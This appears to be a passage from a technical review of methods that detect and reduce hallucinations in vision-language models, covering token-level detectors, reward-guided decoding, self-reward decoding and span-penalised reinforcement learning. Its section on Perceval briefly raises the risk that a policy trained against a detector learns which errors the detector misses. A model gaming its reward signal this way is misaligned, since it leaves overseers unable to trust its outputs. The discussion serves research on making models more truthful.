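These labels cost almost nothing and have exact boundaries, which the human annotators of M-HalDetect often disagreed about. But Llama wasn't given the images, and a statement that differs from the caption can still be true. In one of the paper's examples, "A soldier" becomes "A soldier has no sword in hand", which would be true of most photographs of soldiers.

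### A verdict for each token

Like the M-HalDetect detector, TLDR is a copy of a vision-language model with a new output layer. The model is either PaliGemma-3B or Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, and the new layer is linear. If $z_k$ is the vector that the model computes at token $k$ of the answer, the probability that the token is good is

$$p_k = \sigma(w^\top z_k + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the new layer's weights. The loss is the one that Gunjal and colleagues used for marked spans, with every token treated as a span of its own. Fu and colleagues trained the new layer together with the connector and the language model, using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights frozen and learns a smaller set of changes to add to them. The detector flags a token when $p_k$ is at most 0.5. A sentence passes only if all its tokens pass, and so does an answer.

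The baseline has the same architecture, data and settings, but its loss covers only the last token, so it learns one verdict per answer. All the detectors were tested on errors planted in DOCCI captions held back from training:

| Detector | Tokens judged correctly | Sentences | Whole answers | Average precision for bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR, PaliGemma-3B | 98.6% | 86.5% | 83.1% | 41.3% |
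| Whole-answer baseline, PaliGemma-3B | – | – | 81.1% | – |
| TLDR, Llama-3.2-11B | 98.9% | 90.8% | 88.2% | 45.7% |
| Whole-answer baseline, Llama-3.2-11B | – | – | 86.7% | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 95.5% | 66.9% | 52.9% | 19.7% |

The first column makes the detectors look better than they are, because more than 95% of tokens are good and a detector that never flagged anything would also score above 95%. The last column is more informative. It measures how many of the tokens ranked most suspicious are really bad, and a perfect ranking would score 100%. TLDR scores well below that, but far above GPT-4o.

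TLDR beats the baseline by two points or less on whole answers, so learning where the errors are barely helped it decide whether an answer contains one. The comparison also doesn't test whether a detector can score better by preferring longer text, because each false caption is almost exactly as long as the true one it came from.

### Spatial relations, and how much the image matters

Fu and colleagues broke down the whole-answer accuracy of the PaliGemma detectors by error type. The last column shows TLDR trained with its connector frozen.

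| Error type | Whole-answer baseline | TLDR | TLDR, connector frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 74.1% | 60.2% | 51.8% |
| Counting | 71.0% | 73.9% | 68.1% |
| Small object | 79.0% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Text in the image | 82.6% | 86.5% | 83.7% |
| Visual attribute | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Counterfactual | 87.3% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Attribute binding | 88.1% | 90.6% | 85.0% |
| Object identification | 73.2% | 90.6% | 86.9% |

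TLDR is 60.2% accurate on spatial relations, only ten points better than guessing and 14 points worse than the baseline. Its results in the other categories suggest that it misses too many relation errors, which are the errors current models make most often. If half the captions in each category are correct, TLDR's 90.6% accuracy on attribute binding means that it rejected at most 19% of the correct ones there. At the same rate of false alarms, it missed at least 60% of the planted errors in spatial relations. Fu and colleagues instead suspect the rule that a single flagged token makes the whole answer count as wrong, which would lead TLDR to reject too many correct captions.

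No test removed the image or swapped it for another. The closest test froze the connector, which carries visual information into the language model. This lowered accuracy most on spatial relations and counting, and Fu and colleagues conclude that training the connector ties the detector more closely to the image. But a frozen connector still passes the image on, and freezing it also leaves fewer weights to train. Accuracy on visual attributes didn't change. Perhaps the connector already carried colours well enough, or the text alone often revealed the error, as "a green sky" would. Running the detector on blank images would have helped to settle this.

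Wang and colleagues point out that when a model alters captions without seeing the image, the errors it introduces are often implausible or easy to spot from the language alone. In their own benchmark, they had GPT-5.2 read the altered captions without the images and removed every error it found. After two rounds of planting and removal, GPT-5.2's F1 score with the images had fallen from 0.63 to 0.43, because the captions no longer contained the errors it could catch by reading alone.

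### Prompting a model to correct flagged words

Fu and colleagues designed TLDR for reinforcement learning but did not train a model that way. Min and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to penalize a model for phrases that a detector flagged. Of the three uses that Fu and colleagues tested, only correction steers a model in the strict sense, because it uses the detector's output to change what the model writes.

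Three models each captioned 800 images from WinoGround, a set of photographs built to test whether models can match captions to images. When TLDR flagged a caption, the model received a list of the suspicious words, was asked to look at the image again, and made the smallest changes it could. It was free to keep a flagged word that it thought was right. In the comparison, the model was asked to improve the same captions without the list. People then judged the captions that had changed:

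| Model | Captions flagged | With flagged words: better / same / worse | Without them: better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 25 | 12 / 7 / 2 | 2 / 11 / 2 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 10 | 6 / 1 / 1 | 3 / 1 / 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 25 | 9 / 5 / 2 | 3 / 5 / 1 |

In total, 27 of the 60 flagged captions improved with the list and eight without it. The difference is clear even in such a small sample. Some of it may come from the prompt, which also covered the suspect sentences one by one and included an instruction to pay more attention to the image. A list of randomly chosen words would have been a better control.

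The overall effect was small, though, because TLDR flagged so few captions. The 27 improved captions are about 1% of the 2,400 the models wrote.

### Changes to the underlying model, and faster annotation

The second use is a by-product of training the detector. Fu and colleagues put the original word-prediction layer back on the trained detector, which made it a vision-language model again, with slightly different weights. They did not use the detector's scores for this. They also scaled down the learned changes to the weights, and a quarter of full strength worked best overall. At that setting, Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 67.5% on counting questions and from 61.5% to 65.0% on spatial questions. PaliGemma gained about two points on each.

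They explain this by the detector's loss making good tokens more probable and bad ones less so. That doesn't quite follow, because a language model predicts token $k$ from the vector at token $k-1$, whereas the detector judges token $k$ from the vector at token $k$ itself. The loss therefore never acts directly on the probability of writing the token. At full strength, where the proposed effect should be largest, PaliGemma's accuracy on spatial questions fell from 78.3% to 2.1%. A more modest explanation is that training on checking text against images improved some shared visual features.

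The share of PaliGemma's captions with a hallucination also appeared to fall, from 17.5% to 4.0%. But this measurement is far from independent, because TLDR detected the hallucinations and the new weights came from training TLDR. The results also omit recall and caption length.

The third use is helping people correct captions. Three annotators corrected machine-written captions from PixelProse, a public dataset. They averaged 33 seconds per caption with TLDR's highlighting and 111 seconds when they knew only that the caption was bad. They checked each other's corrections afterwards, but Fu and colleagues did not compare the quality of corrections made with and without highlighting. Highlighting could save time partly by drawing attention away from the other words, in which case errors that the detector missed would stay in the corrected captions.

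### HalLoc: planted errors that imitate real ones

In *HalLoc*, Park, Kim and Kim (2025) tried harder to make planted errors realistic. Some of their false details borrow a property from another object in the image, such as a "glass shelf" in a room with a glass window. Others use things that often occur together, and some are wrong answers that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP had given about the image. GPT-4 worked these details into correct text and checked the result. This process often failed with captions, where only 30% of attempts to plant a relation error succeeded.

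The dataset has 155,953 samples with labels for every token. People checked 300 of them and agreed that the marked words were false 91% of the time.

Park and colleagues then trained a small detector, HalLocalizer, with a separate output for each of four error types. It builds on VisualBERT, an older network that processes text and image features together. These are its F1 scores on held-out samples:

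| Text | Average length | Object | Attribute | Relation | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 1 word | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Single sentences | 7 words | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Captions | 58 words | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Adding internal vectors from InternVL, a larger vision-language model, raised the attribute score on short answers to 0.94 but lowered it on captions to 0.37. With all error types combined, the best version reached 0.95 on short answers, but flagging every word would score the same because 91% of the words are false. Captions are a better test because only 5% of their words are false. The combined score there was 0.71. The detector missed about three in ten false words, and about three in ten of its flags were wrong. Flagging the words to which LLaVA gave a low probability scored only 0.17.

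HalLoc also tests the detector by adding noise to the parts of the image that show correctly described objects. If the detector checks words against the image, hiding those objects should raise the hallucination probability it assigns to the words describing them. The average probability rose only from 19.7% to 20.8% at the strongest noise setting. Park and colleagues interpret this as a sensible, gradual response to uncertainty. It could equally mean that the detector hardly uses the image, or that the noise was too weak to hide the objects.

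### Do detectors trained on planted errors catch real ones?

Fu and colleagues had people check TLDR on 100 samples with captions that models had written unaided. They report a "sentence-level" false negative rate of 9.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B, and similar rates for two other models. It isn't clear what this is a percentage of. On the full set of WinoGround images, TLDR flagged 0.48% of Qwen2-VL-7B's sentences. If the 9.8% is a share of all sentences, TLDR caught fewer than one false sentence in twenty. If it is a share of the false sentences, TLDR caught nine in ten, but Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model from 2024, would have made an error only about once in 190 sentences, which is hard to believe.

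Real errors are probably harder to detect than planted ones because a model hallucinates what its language priors make likely, and a detector built from a similar model has similar priors. Wang and colleagues give the example of a screenshot whose caption mentions the Safari icon in a Mac's dock. The icon is normally there but was missing from this image, and most of the models they tested overlooked the error. A planted error, by contrast, is a local change to otherwise correct text. The planted errors in *ZINA* (2025) have much the same mix of types as real ones, except for fewer attribute errors, but a similar mix doesn't make them equally hard to spot.

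Planted errors are useful for comparing detectors, but they are a poor guide to how many errors a detector will miss as a reward model. Wang and colleagues found far lower scores on real errors, though the models ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds (a rank correlation of 0.86). Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, found something similar with errors that people had invented. They used ten vision-language models as detectors, and F1 scores on the invented errors correlated with scores on five models' own errors at between 0.71 and 0.92. Yet one detector, Gemma 3, labelled 66% of the invented samples correctly and only 46% to 57% of the models' answers.

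An alternative is to train on real errors. *MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combined human-marked errors with planted ones, and its detector of 4 billion parameters beat GPT-4o by nearly 13 points on a benchmark built in a similar way. *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used only unedited answers, from six models, with labels for each word. HalLocalizer's design, retrained separately for five of those models, had an F1 score of 66% on answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 47% to 53% on the other four. A single linear layer did slightly better on average. GPT-6.1-sol, prompted without special training, averaged 71%, though it had also helped produce the labels.

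Their most encouraging result came from a detector built on Qwen3.8-27B. They trained it on labelled answers from five of the models and tested it on the sixth, Qwen3.5-4B. Training raised its F1 score on that model from 52.4% to 64.5%, so at least some of what it learned from real errors carried over to a model whose errors it had not seen. But these answers average about ten words, and long captions are likely to be harder.

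## Reward-guided decoding: using a detector while the answer is written

M-HalDetect's detector chose among finished descriptions, and TLDR flagged words in finished captions. By then, a false sentence may already have led to others. Mañas and colleagues score candidate sentences while the policy is writing and continue only from the best one. The policy's weights don't change, and the user decides how to balance accuracy against completeness. On COCO photographs, this halved the share of objects mentioned by LLaVA-1.5 that were not in the image, without lowering recall. A later method, Phase-wise Self-Reward Decoding, derives its detector from the policy's own judgments, so it depends on how many of its own errors the policy can recognise.

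### Two reward models and a weight

The hallucination reward model starts from PaliGemma-3B, one of the two models behind TLDR, and adds a layer that gives each answer a single score, as in LLaVA-RLHF. Mañas and colleagues took preference pairs from four public sources: 9,400 from LLaVA-RLHF, whose model put more false objects in its captions than LLaVA-1.5 did; 5,700 from RLHF-V; 17,000 from POVID, which plants errors in correct answers; and 7,500 from SugarCrepe, which pairs true captions with subtly altered ones. They held back a fifth of each set for testing and trained on the rest.

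Write $r^+$ for the score of the preferred answer and $r^-$ for that of the dispreferred one. The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hal}} = -\log\sigma(r^+ - r^-) + (r^+ - 1)^2 + (r^-)^2$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which constrains only the difference between scores. The other two terms pull the scores of preferred answers towards 1 and dispreferred ones towards 0, so that the score is on the same scale as a second reward. The score is still not the probability that an answer is true, because a preferred answer with two errors is pulled towards 1 if the answer it is paired with has five.

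The second reward estimates recall, using existing tools. An object detector, OWLv2, lists the objects in the image. A grammar tool picks out the nouns in the caption, and a language model named Sentence-BERT compares the two lists by meaning, so that "sofa" can match "couch". The reward is

$$r_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\text{nouns in the caption that match a detected object}}{\text{objects detected in the image}}$$

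The formula doesn't penalize false nouns. As written, it could also credit a caption twice for one couch if the caption later calls it a sofa. The tools are also weak. On COCO, 63% of the objects OWLv2 reported were correct, and it found 56% of the objects present.

The two rewards combine into one score for a caption $y$:

$$s(I,x,y) = w\, r_{\text{hal}}(I,x,y) + (1-w)\, r_{\text{rec}}(I,x,y)$$

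The user sets the weight $w$ between 0 and 1 when asking for the caption. The system then works sentence by sentence:

1. The policy samples $k$ candidates for the next sentence.
2. The system adds each candidate to the caption so far and computes $s$ for the result.
3. It keeps the candidate with the highest score and discards the rest.
4. It repeats these steps until the policy ends its text.

The system scores only at full stops because the reward model might mark down half a sentence just for breaking off.

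### One step in the living room

Suppose the caption of the living room so far is "A cat lies on a couch." The object detector has correctly found all six objects (cat, couch, table, cup, laptop, plant), and the policy offers three candidates:

- **A:** "The cat looks relaxed."
- **B:** "On the table in front of it, a blue cup stands next to a laptop."
- **C:** "On the table are a cup, a laptop and a spoon, and a plant stands in the corner."

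With invented scores from the hallucination reward model, the step looks like this:

| Candidate | $r_{\text{hal}}$ | $r_{\text{rec}}$ | $s$ at $w=1$ | $s$ at $w=0.5$ | $s$ at $w=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 2/6 = 0.33 | **0.95** | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.82 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.82 | **0.83** | 0.83 |
| C | 0.40 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | **0.85** |

With all the weight on the hallucination reward, the system picks the sentence that mentions no new objects, because such a sentence can hardly be wrong. With equal weights, it picks B. When the hallucination reward's weight is 0.25, it picks the sentence that mentions the plant, even though that sentence also mentions the spoon.

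The same weight can have different effects on different images. One more matching noun adds $(1-w)/n$ to the score, where $n$ is the number of detected objects. Mañas and colleagues counted an average of 21.4 detected objects in COCO images and 9.9 in AMBER images. At $w=0.25$, an extra matching noun adds about 0.035 points for a typical COCO image and 0.076 for an AMBER one, so the system accepts more risk to mention an object in AMBER.

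### Accuracy against completeness

Mañas and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 COCO images and on AMBER, with 30 candidates per sentence. The first row shows ordinary decoding at temperature 0.

| Weight on the hallucination reward | COCO: CHAIR-i | COCO: CHAIR-s | COCO: recall | AMBER: answers with a false object | AMBER: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 15.05% | 48.9% | 81.3% | 31.8% | 49.3% |
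| 1 | 4.53% | 18.2% | 76.0% | 15.9% | 52.4% |
| 0.75 | 4.76% | 19.3% | 76.8% | 17.3% | 56.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.34% | 22.5% | 78.6% | 25.4% | 60.8% |
| 0.25 | 7.67% | 32.6% | 81.6% | 37.7% | 63.8% |
| 0 | 24.20% | 73.4% | 85.2% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

Among the rows below ordinary decoding in the table, each successive row has higher recall but more hallucination. Mañas and colleagues regard this trade-off as inherent in such models. Guided decoding still improved on ordinary decoding. At a weight of 0.25, it halved CHAIR-i on COCO while recall stayed level. On AMBER, putting full weight on the hallucination reward halved the share of answers with a false object and slightly raised recall. Sampling more candidates also improved both measures, because a larger set is more likely to include a sentence that is both true and informative.

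The best weight for COCO would work poorly on AMBER, where more answers contained a false object with a weight of 0.25 than with ordinary decoding. A developer would have to tune the weight on images like those users will submit.

The guided captions had a lower hallucination rate even though they were longer, averaging 96 words on COCO at full weight, compared with 90 for ordinary decoding. But they may have become vaguer. In one published example, the ordinary caption describes a bear looking at two frisbees. The guided caption at full weight correctly calls the animal an otter, but calls the frisbees "two circular objects". Gunjal and colleagues had noticed the same tendency after optimisation, and it shows up in CHAIR evaluation at most as a loss of recall.

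Prompting for accuracy reduced hallucination much less than reward-guided decoding did. With a prompt to describe only what it could verify, LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR-i of 13.5%. Mañas and colleagues replaced their hallucination reward model with SigLIP, an existing network that scores how well a text matches an image. At full weight, SigLIP gave a CHAIR-i of 7.2% and a recall of 73.7%. Their trained reward model did better on both measures, although SigLIP could score only the latest sentence and not the whole caption.

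The gains were smaller for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, whose developers had already used preference pairs to reduce hallucination. At full weight, its CHAIR-i on COCO fell from 5.8% to 4.4% and its recall from 71.5% to 69.5%. At equal weights, CHAIR-i was 4.8% and recall did not change. The model had fewer hallucinations to remove, but the low sampling temperature may also have limited the gain. Mañas and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2 for this model and 1.0 for LLaVA-1.5, so its candidates must have been more alike. Even a modest improvement is useful, because they did not retrain the reward models for this model.

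### Why sentences are cheaper to select than captions

Guided decoding with five candidates per sentence had a lower CHAIR-i than best-of-n selection from 30 complete captions with the same reward model. This is because best-of-n needs a caption in which every sentence is good, while guided decoding can choose each sentence separately. Suppose each sentence the policy writes has a 50% chance of being free of hallucination, independently of the others, and the detector never errs. A five-sentence caption is then clean 3% of the time, and a set of 30 includes a clean one 61% of the time. Choosing each sentence from five candidates produces a clean caption 85% of the time and requires generating 25 sentences instead of 150.

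It is still much slower than ordinary decoding. Mañas and colleagues measured these times on one A100 graphics processor:

| Method | CHAIR-i on COCO | Seconds per caption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 15.05% | 1.35 |
| Beam search, 30 beams | 15.68% | 15.14 |
| Guided decoding, 10 candidates | 5.76% | 6.79 |
| Guided decoding, 30 candidates | 4.53% | 14.78 |

Beam search keeps the 30 most probable partial texts at every step. It took about as long as guided decoding with 30 candidates and removed no hallucinations, so extra search helps only if the score guiding it relates to the image. Guided decoding got most of its benefit from the first ten candidates, and the other 20 took eight more seconds to improve the result by 1.2 points.

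The policy writes about 30 times as much text as in ordinary decoding, but the 15-second wait is only 11 times as long because the processor generates the candidates in parallel. This shortens the wait without reducing the computation, so a company serving many users would still pay for most of it.

Choosing the best next sentence can also be short-sighted, since a true sentence may lead the policy towards a topic where it starts guessing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension*, had already guided captions sentence by sentence with a model that tries to look ahead. For sentence $y_i$, they trained it so that

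$$V(y_i, I) \approx r(y_i, I) + \gamma\, V(y_{i+1}, I)$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $y_{i+1}$ is a sentence that the policy wrote next, and $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. The reward was a text-image similarity score from the policy's own image encoder. In blind comparisons on 200 images, people preferred these captions to ordinary ones 75.8% of the time, and to captions guided by the similarity score alone 62.4% of the time. The raters judged which caption was better, not only which was more truthful, but the second result does suggest that looking ahead is worth something.

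### How far to trust the reward model

The hallucination reward model scored the right answer higher in 82.1% of the held-out pairs. On 5,000 pairs from VLFeedback, a dataset it had not been trained on, its accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each VLFeedback pair contained the best and worst answers to a prompt, which should be easy to tell apart, although "best" in that dataset depends on more than hallucination.

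Neither test matches how the reward model is used during decoding, where it compares unfinished captions that differ only in their last sentence. The evidence that it does this well enough is indirect. CHAIR scores fell, and they are based on human annotations rather than on the reward model.

Hallucination increased when Mañas and colleagues added RLAIF-V, a set of 83,000 pairs labelled by open models, to the training data. CHAIR-i on COCO at equal weights rose from 5.3% to 7.8%. On AMBER, the share of answers with a false object rose from 25.4% to 33.2%, slightly above ordinary decoding. They conclude that the mix of data matters and that POVID's pairs are an important part of it. Their evidence for POVID is weaker than they suggest, because they removed it only from the mix that included RLAIF-V, and on AMBER removing it lowered the share to 29.3%.

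The recall reward can also fit one benchmark better than another. Replacing OWLv2 with DETR, an object detector trained on COCO's categories, raised recall at equal weights from 78.6% to 82.0% on COCO but lowered it from 60.8% to 53.5% on AMBER. Some of the gain on COCO probably comes from rewarding the same objects that the benchmark counts.

Every measure in these experiments concerns objects. Mañas and colleagues chose object errors because programs can count them, and left attributes, numbers and spatial relations to later work. The hallucination reward model may well have learned something about colours and positions from its training pairs, but the experiments didn't measure whether guided captions get them right more often.

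### A reward model made from the policy's own judgments

*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents Phase-wise Self-Reward Decoding (PSRD), a method designed to use a reward model that needs no human labels. The policy evaluates its own text in advance, and a small, fast model learns to reproduce those evaluations.

Zhang and colleagues use "phase" to mean a short stretch of text, usually a clause between punctuation marks or conjunctions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 500 COCO images, hallucinated words were most frequent at the start of a phase. They take this to mean that the model loses its grounding in the image when it changes topic. A simpler explanation is that their measure can flag only words for objects, which may tend to come early in a clause. Either way, it makes sense to intervene at the first words, because they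 largely determine which object the clause will mention.

LLaVA-1.5-7B generated the examples by describing COCO images under four conditions: with the original image or a noisy copy, and with an ordinary prompt or one that encouraged plausible additions. The model then received the original image with each phrase from these descriptions, and classified the phrase by whether every object, number, position and attribute in it was correct. This produced about 400,000 accepted phrases and 40,000 rejected ones.

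The reward model is a version of CLIP, which turns an image and a text into vectors and scores their match by the cosine of the angle between them. Let $c^+$ be the score of an accepted phrase and $c^-$ that of a rejected phrase for the same image. Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be LLaVA's confidence in the two verdicts. Apart from a small extra term that draws the rejected phrases for an image closer together, the loss is

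$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[p^+ p^- \big(-\log\sigma(c^+ - c^-) + 2.4\,\max(0,\; c^- - c^+ + 0.3)\big)\Big]$$

The first part rewards a higher score for the accepted phrase, and the second penalizes a lead of less than 0.3. The factor $p^+p^-$ reduces the influence of doubtful verdicts, but not of confident mistakes. If LLaVA is 90% sure of both verdicts, the pair has a weight of 0.81, whether or not they are correct; at 60%, the weight is 0.36.

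While the policy writes, the reward model scores each new phase. If the score passes a threshold, the policy continues. If not, the system returns to the start of the phase and tries up to four other likely first words. If they all fail, it uses contrastive decoding, which compares the policy's predictions with those it makes from a noisy image and favours words that depend on the clear image. The system strengthens this correction until a phase passes or the strength reaches a limit. If no phase passes, it keeps the best uncorrected attempt. In the living room example, a low score for "next to a spoon" might lead the system to try a phase that begins with "in front of".

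### The 50% reduction

Zhang and colleagues report that PSRD cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination by 50%. The figure refers to the first row below:

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With PSRD |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER: false share of objects mentioned | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| AMBER: answers with a false object | 36.4% | 20.1% |
| AMBER: recall | 51.0% | 48.2% |
| Object HalBench: answers with a false object | 46.3% | 10.1% |
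| MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination | 76% | 49% |

Most of this improvement seems to come from trying other first words. With only the most probable first word, the false share on AMBER was 8.5%, no better than without PSRD. It fell to 6.8% with three first words and 3.9% with five. Leaving out contrastive decoding lowered the false share further, to 3.5%, but recall dropped to 41.7%. Replacing the reward model with an untrained CLIP raised the false share to 8.7%, so the training on LLaVA's verdicts clearly mattered.

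The results that Zhang and colleagues list for guided decoding under LLaVA-1.5-7B match those that Mañas and colleagues published for another model, SmolVLM-2. Guided decoding's actual results for LLaVA-1.5-7B at full weight are a false share of 3.4%, false objects in 15.9% of answers and a recall of 52.4%. All three are better than PSRD's. PSRD's advantage is that it needs no preference data.

On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, PSRD reduced the share of answers with a false object from 37.6% to 21.1%, but recall fell from 55.8% to 45.3%. The model therefore mentioned almost a fifth fewer real objects than before, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a slight reduction.

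The reward model in that test was trained on LLaVA-1.5's judgments. A reward model trained on LLaVA-NeXT's own judgments brought little improvement. Zhang and colleagues also used the LLaVA-1.5 reward model for InstructBLIP, because InstructBLIP was poor at judging its own text. The term "self-reward" is therefore inaccurate for LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, and these results show that not every model can provide a useful reward signal for its own output.

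### Can a model report errors it does not see?

If a model wrote "spoon" because it mistakenly recognized a spoon in the image, it should also accept the word when it checks its own text. Self-judgment still catches some hallucinations because models often write things they would reject if asked about them directly, like the apples and oranges at the fruit stand. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to language priors, which influence a long description more than the answer to a direct question.

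They measured the gap by asking LLaVA-1.5-7B whether each hallucinated object in its captions of 500 COCO images was really there. Removing the objects it denied lowered CHAIR-i from 14.3% to 9.3%, so it had denied about four in ten. This is a best case for self-correction, because they asked only about objects they already knew to be false. A system in practical use would also lose real objects that the model wrongly denied. Their training method also checked objects against COCO's annotations, so the training signal did not come from the model alone.

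Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, found a similar limit in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. When asked separately about the objects they had hallucinated, the models answered "no" for between 44% and 62% of them and "yes" for the rest. Many of the latter had as high a probability of "yes" as real objects, so a stricter threshold could not separate the two.

This makes the quality of PSRD's labels look less certain. Zhang and colleagues compared 3,407 of LLaVA's verdicts with those of AMBER's own checking tool and found that 87.4% agreed. Their other figures imply that LLaVA missed only 11% to 16% of the hallucinations, depending on which label they counted as positive. But they also imply that at least 38% of the samples were hallucinated, far more than in LLaVA's ordinary descriptions. Many of the errors were probably provoked with noise or leading prompts, and these may be easier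 for a model to reject than the errors it makes without them.

Some of the errors that a model affirms when asked directly still leave traces in its internal vectors. Wang and Lai trained a simple linear scorer on those vectors, without human labels, and combined its scores with the model's answers. Their system rejects a fixed share of the objects the model mentions, starting with the most suspicious, and makes the model rewrite the text from that point. When it rejected 20% of LLaVA-1.5's mentions, 177 hallucinated objects remained in 500 COCO captions, compared with 204 when it used the answers alone and 422 in the original captions. (These counts leave out cases where CHAIR wrongly counts a word as an object, such as the colour orange.) The internal signal therefore helps, but most of the reduction comes from the direct question. Recall fell only from 80.1% to 77.8%, and captions took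 only 18% longer to write, whereas guided decoding with ten candidates took five times as long as ordinary decoding.

For attributes, there may be more to gain from a model's internal vectors. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two models questions such as what colour a traffic light was. When a model answered wrongly, they tested whether the right answer could be read from the vectors for the part of the image showing the object. They estimate that it could in 84% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70% of Qwen2.5-VL's, with lower bounds of 78% and 61%. In the remaining errors, the evidence seems never to have reached the language model, so self-questioning would not recover it. A model checking its own caption would probably correct a smaller share of its errors than these estimates, because the test used the object's location and the correct answer, and the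 model would have neither.

Self-judgment is less useful when checking is as hard as answering. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had six small models choose the best of their own four answers to geometry problems. For four of the six, taking the most common answer worked better. One model scored 44.2% with a single answer but only 27.5% when it chose among four, and the latter score rose to 31.6% when it chose without the diagram. Outside judges can also be unreliable. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) found that vision-language models used as evaluators missed more than half of the planted errors in some tests, though they did better when comparing two outputs than when scoring one. That difference favours guided decoding, which only has to rank candidates, over PSRD, which has to decide whether a single phase is good enough.

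Checking for hallucinations during decoding can also shift errors to objects the check doesn't cover. Wang and Lai tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 AMBER images, checking only the objects on AMBER's official list, and used Claude Opus 5.5 as a blind judge to find false objects of any kind. Hallucinated objects on the list disappeared, but those outside it rose from 153 to 210, partly because the model replaced rejected words with others that weren't on the list. The total fell by a third, from 312 to 210, whereas scoring with the official list alone would have shown no hallucinations. Extending the check to a much larger vocabulary reduced the total to 9, but the captions also lost 24% of their real objects.

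## Perceval: penalising only the phrases a detector flags

Reward-guided decoding makes the user wait while a detector checks each sentence. Training the policy on the detector's output moves this checking to the developer's training run, but the policy may also learn which errors the detector misses. In April 2026, Min and colleagues tried this kind of training with Perceval, a detector that quotes the false phrases in an answer. During reinforcement learning, they lowered the advantage of those phrases and left it unchanged for the rest of the answer. The trained policies answered more questions correctly on most tests. Min and colleagues also argue that the method avoids reward hacking, but their evidence comes from Perceval itself.

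The policies here answer questions about images instead of writing captions. They write out their reasoning and then give a final answer, and a program rewards them if the answer is correct. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose the question about the living room is whether the cup is to the left or right of the laptop. A policy reasons that a red cup stands to the left of the laptop, next to a spoon, and answers "left". The answer is correct, so plain GRPO makes the whole text more probable, including the mentions of the red cup and the spoon.

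### A detector that quotes the errors

To train Perceval, Min and colleagues took most of their images and questions from visual search datasets, whose questions are about small objects in large images, and a smaller share from mathematics and general reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, wrote three answers to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from Google, then checked the answers claim by claim. The errors were therefore a model's own mistakes, unlike the planted errors used for TLDR.

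Perceval is a copy of Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to reproduce Gemini's checks. It writes out reasoning about each claim, then either marks the answer correct or lists the exact phrases that are wrong. The policy is another copy of Qwen2.5-VL of the same size, so the two may share some weaknesses in perception, though Gemini's labels should partly correct for this.

Under the instructions Min and colleagues published in a supplement, the checker should report clear factual errors or missing critical information and accept reasonable interpretations. But its output can contain only phrases from the answer, so it cannot record an omission.

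One published example shows a man on a red bicycle. The policy's answer mentions a promotional surfboard behind him, and Perceval correctly flags this on the grounds that the object looks like a tyre. It also flags "The man is riding a bicycle", on the grounds that his feet are on the pedals and he is therefore stationary. He may well be stationary, but this is a poor reason, since feet on the pedals more naturally suggest that he is riding. We can't tell from one example how common such verdicts are. Min and colleagues report no accuracy figure for Perceval as a detector, so we don't know how many false phrases it misses or how many true ones it flags.

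### From one advantage to many

Plain GRPO gives every token of answer $i$ the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$, but Perceval's list makes it possible to treat tokens differently. Let $m_{i,t}$ be 1 if token $t$ lies inside a phrase that Perceval quoted, and 0 otherwise. The new advantage is

$$\hat{A}'_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i - \alpha\, m_{i,t}\,|\hat{A}_i|$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. For an unflagged token the second term vanishes and nothing changes. A flagged token ends up with $(1-\alpha)\hat{A}_i$ if the advantage is positive and $(1+\alpha)\hat{A}_i$ if it is negative. The absolute value is there so that the adjustment always points downwards. Simply multiplying by $1-\alpha$ would have turned an advantage of −1 into −0.9, which would protect false phrases in bad answers.

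Min and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ in their main experiments. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and half the answers in the group are right. The mean and the standard deviation are then both 0.5, so right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1:

| | Unflagged token | Flagged token |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 |

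The flagged token in the right answer still has a positive advantage. When the policy gets the side of the laptop right, training makes "next to a spoon" more probable, though by slightly less than the true words around it. Even at the maximum $\alpha$ of 1, the token's advantage would only fall to zero.

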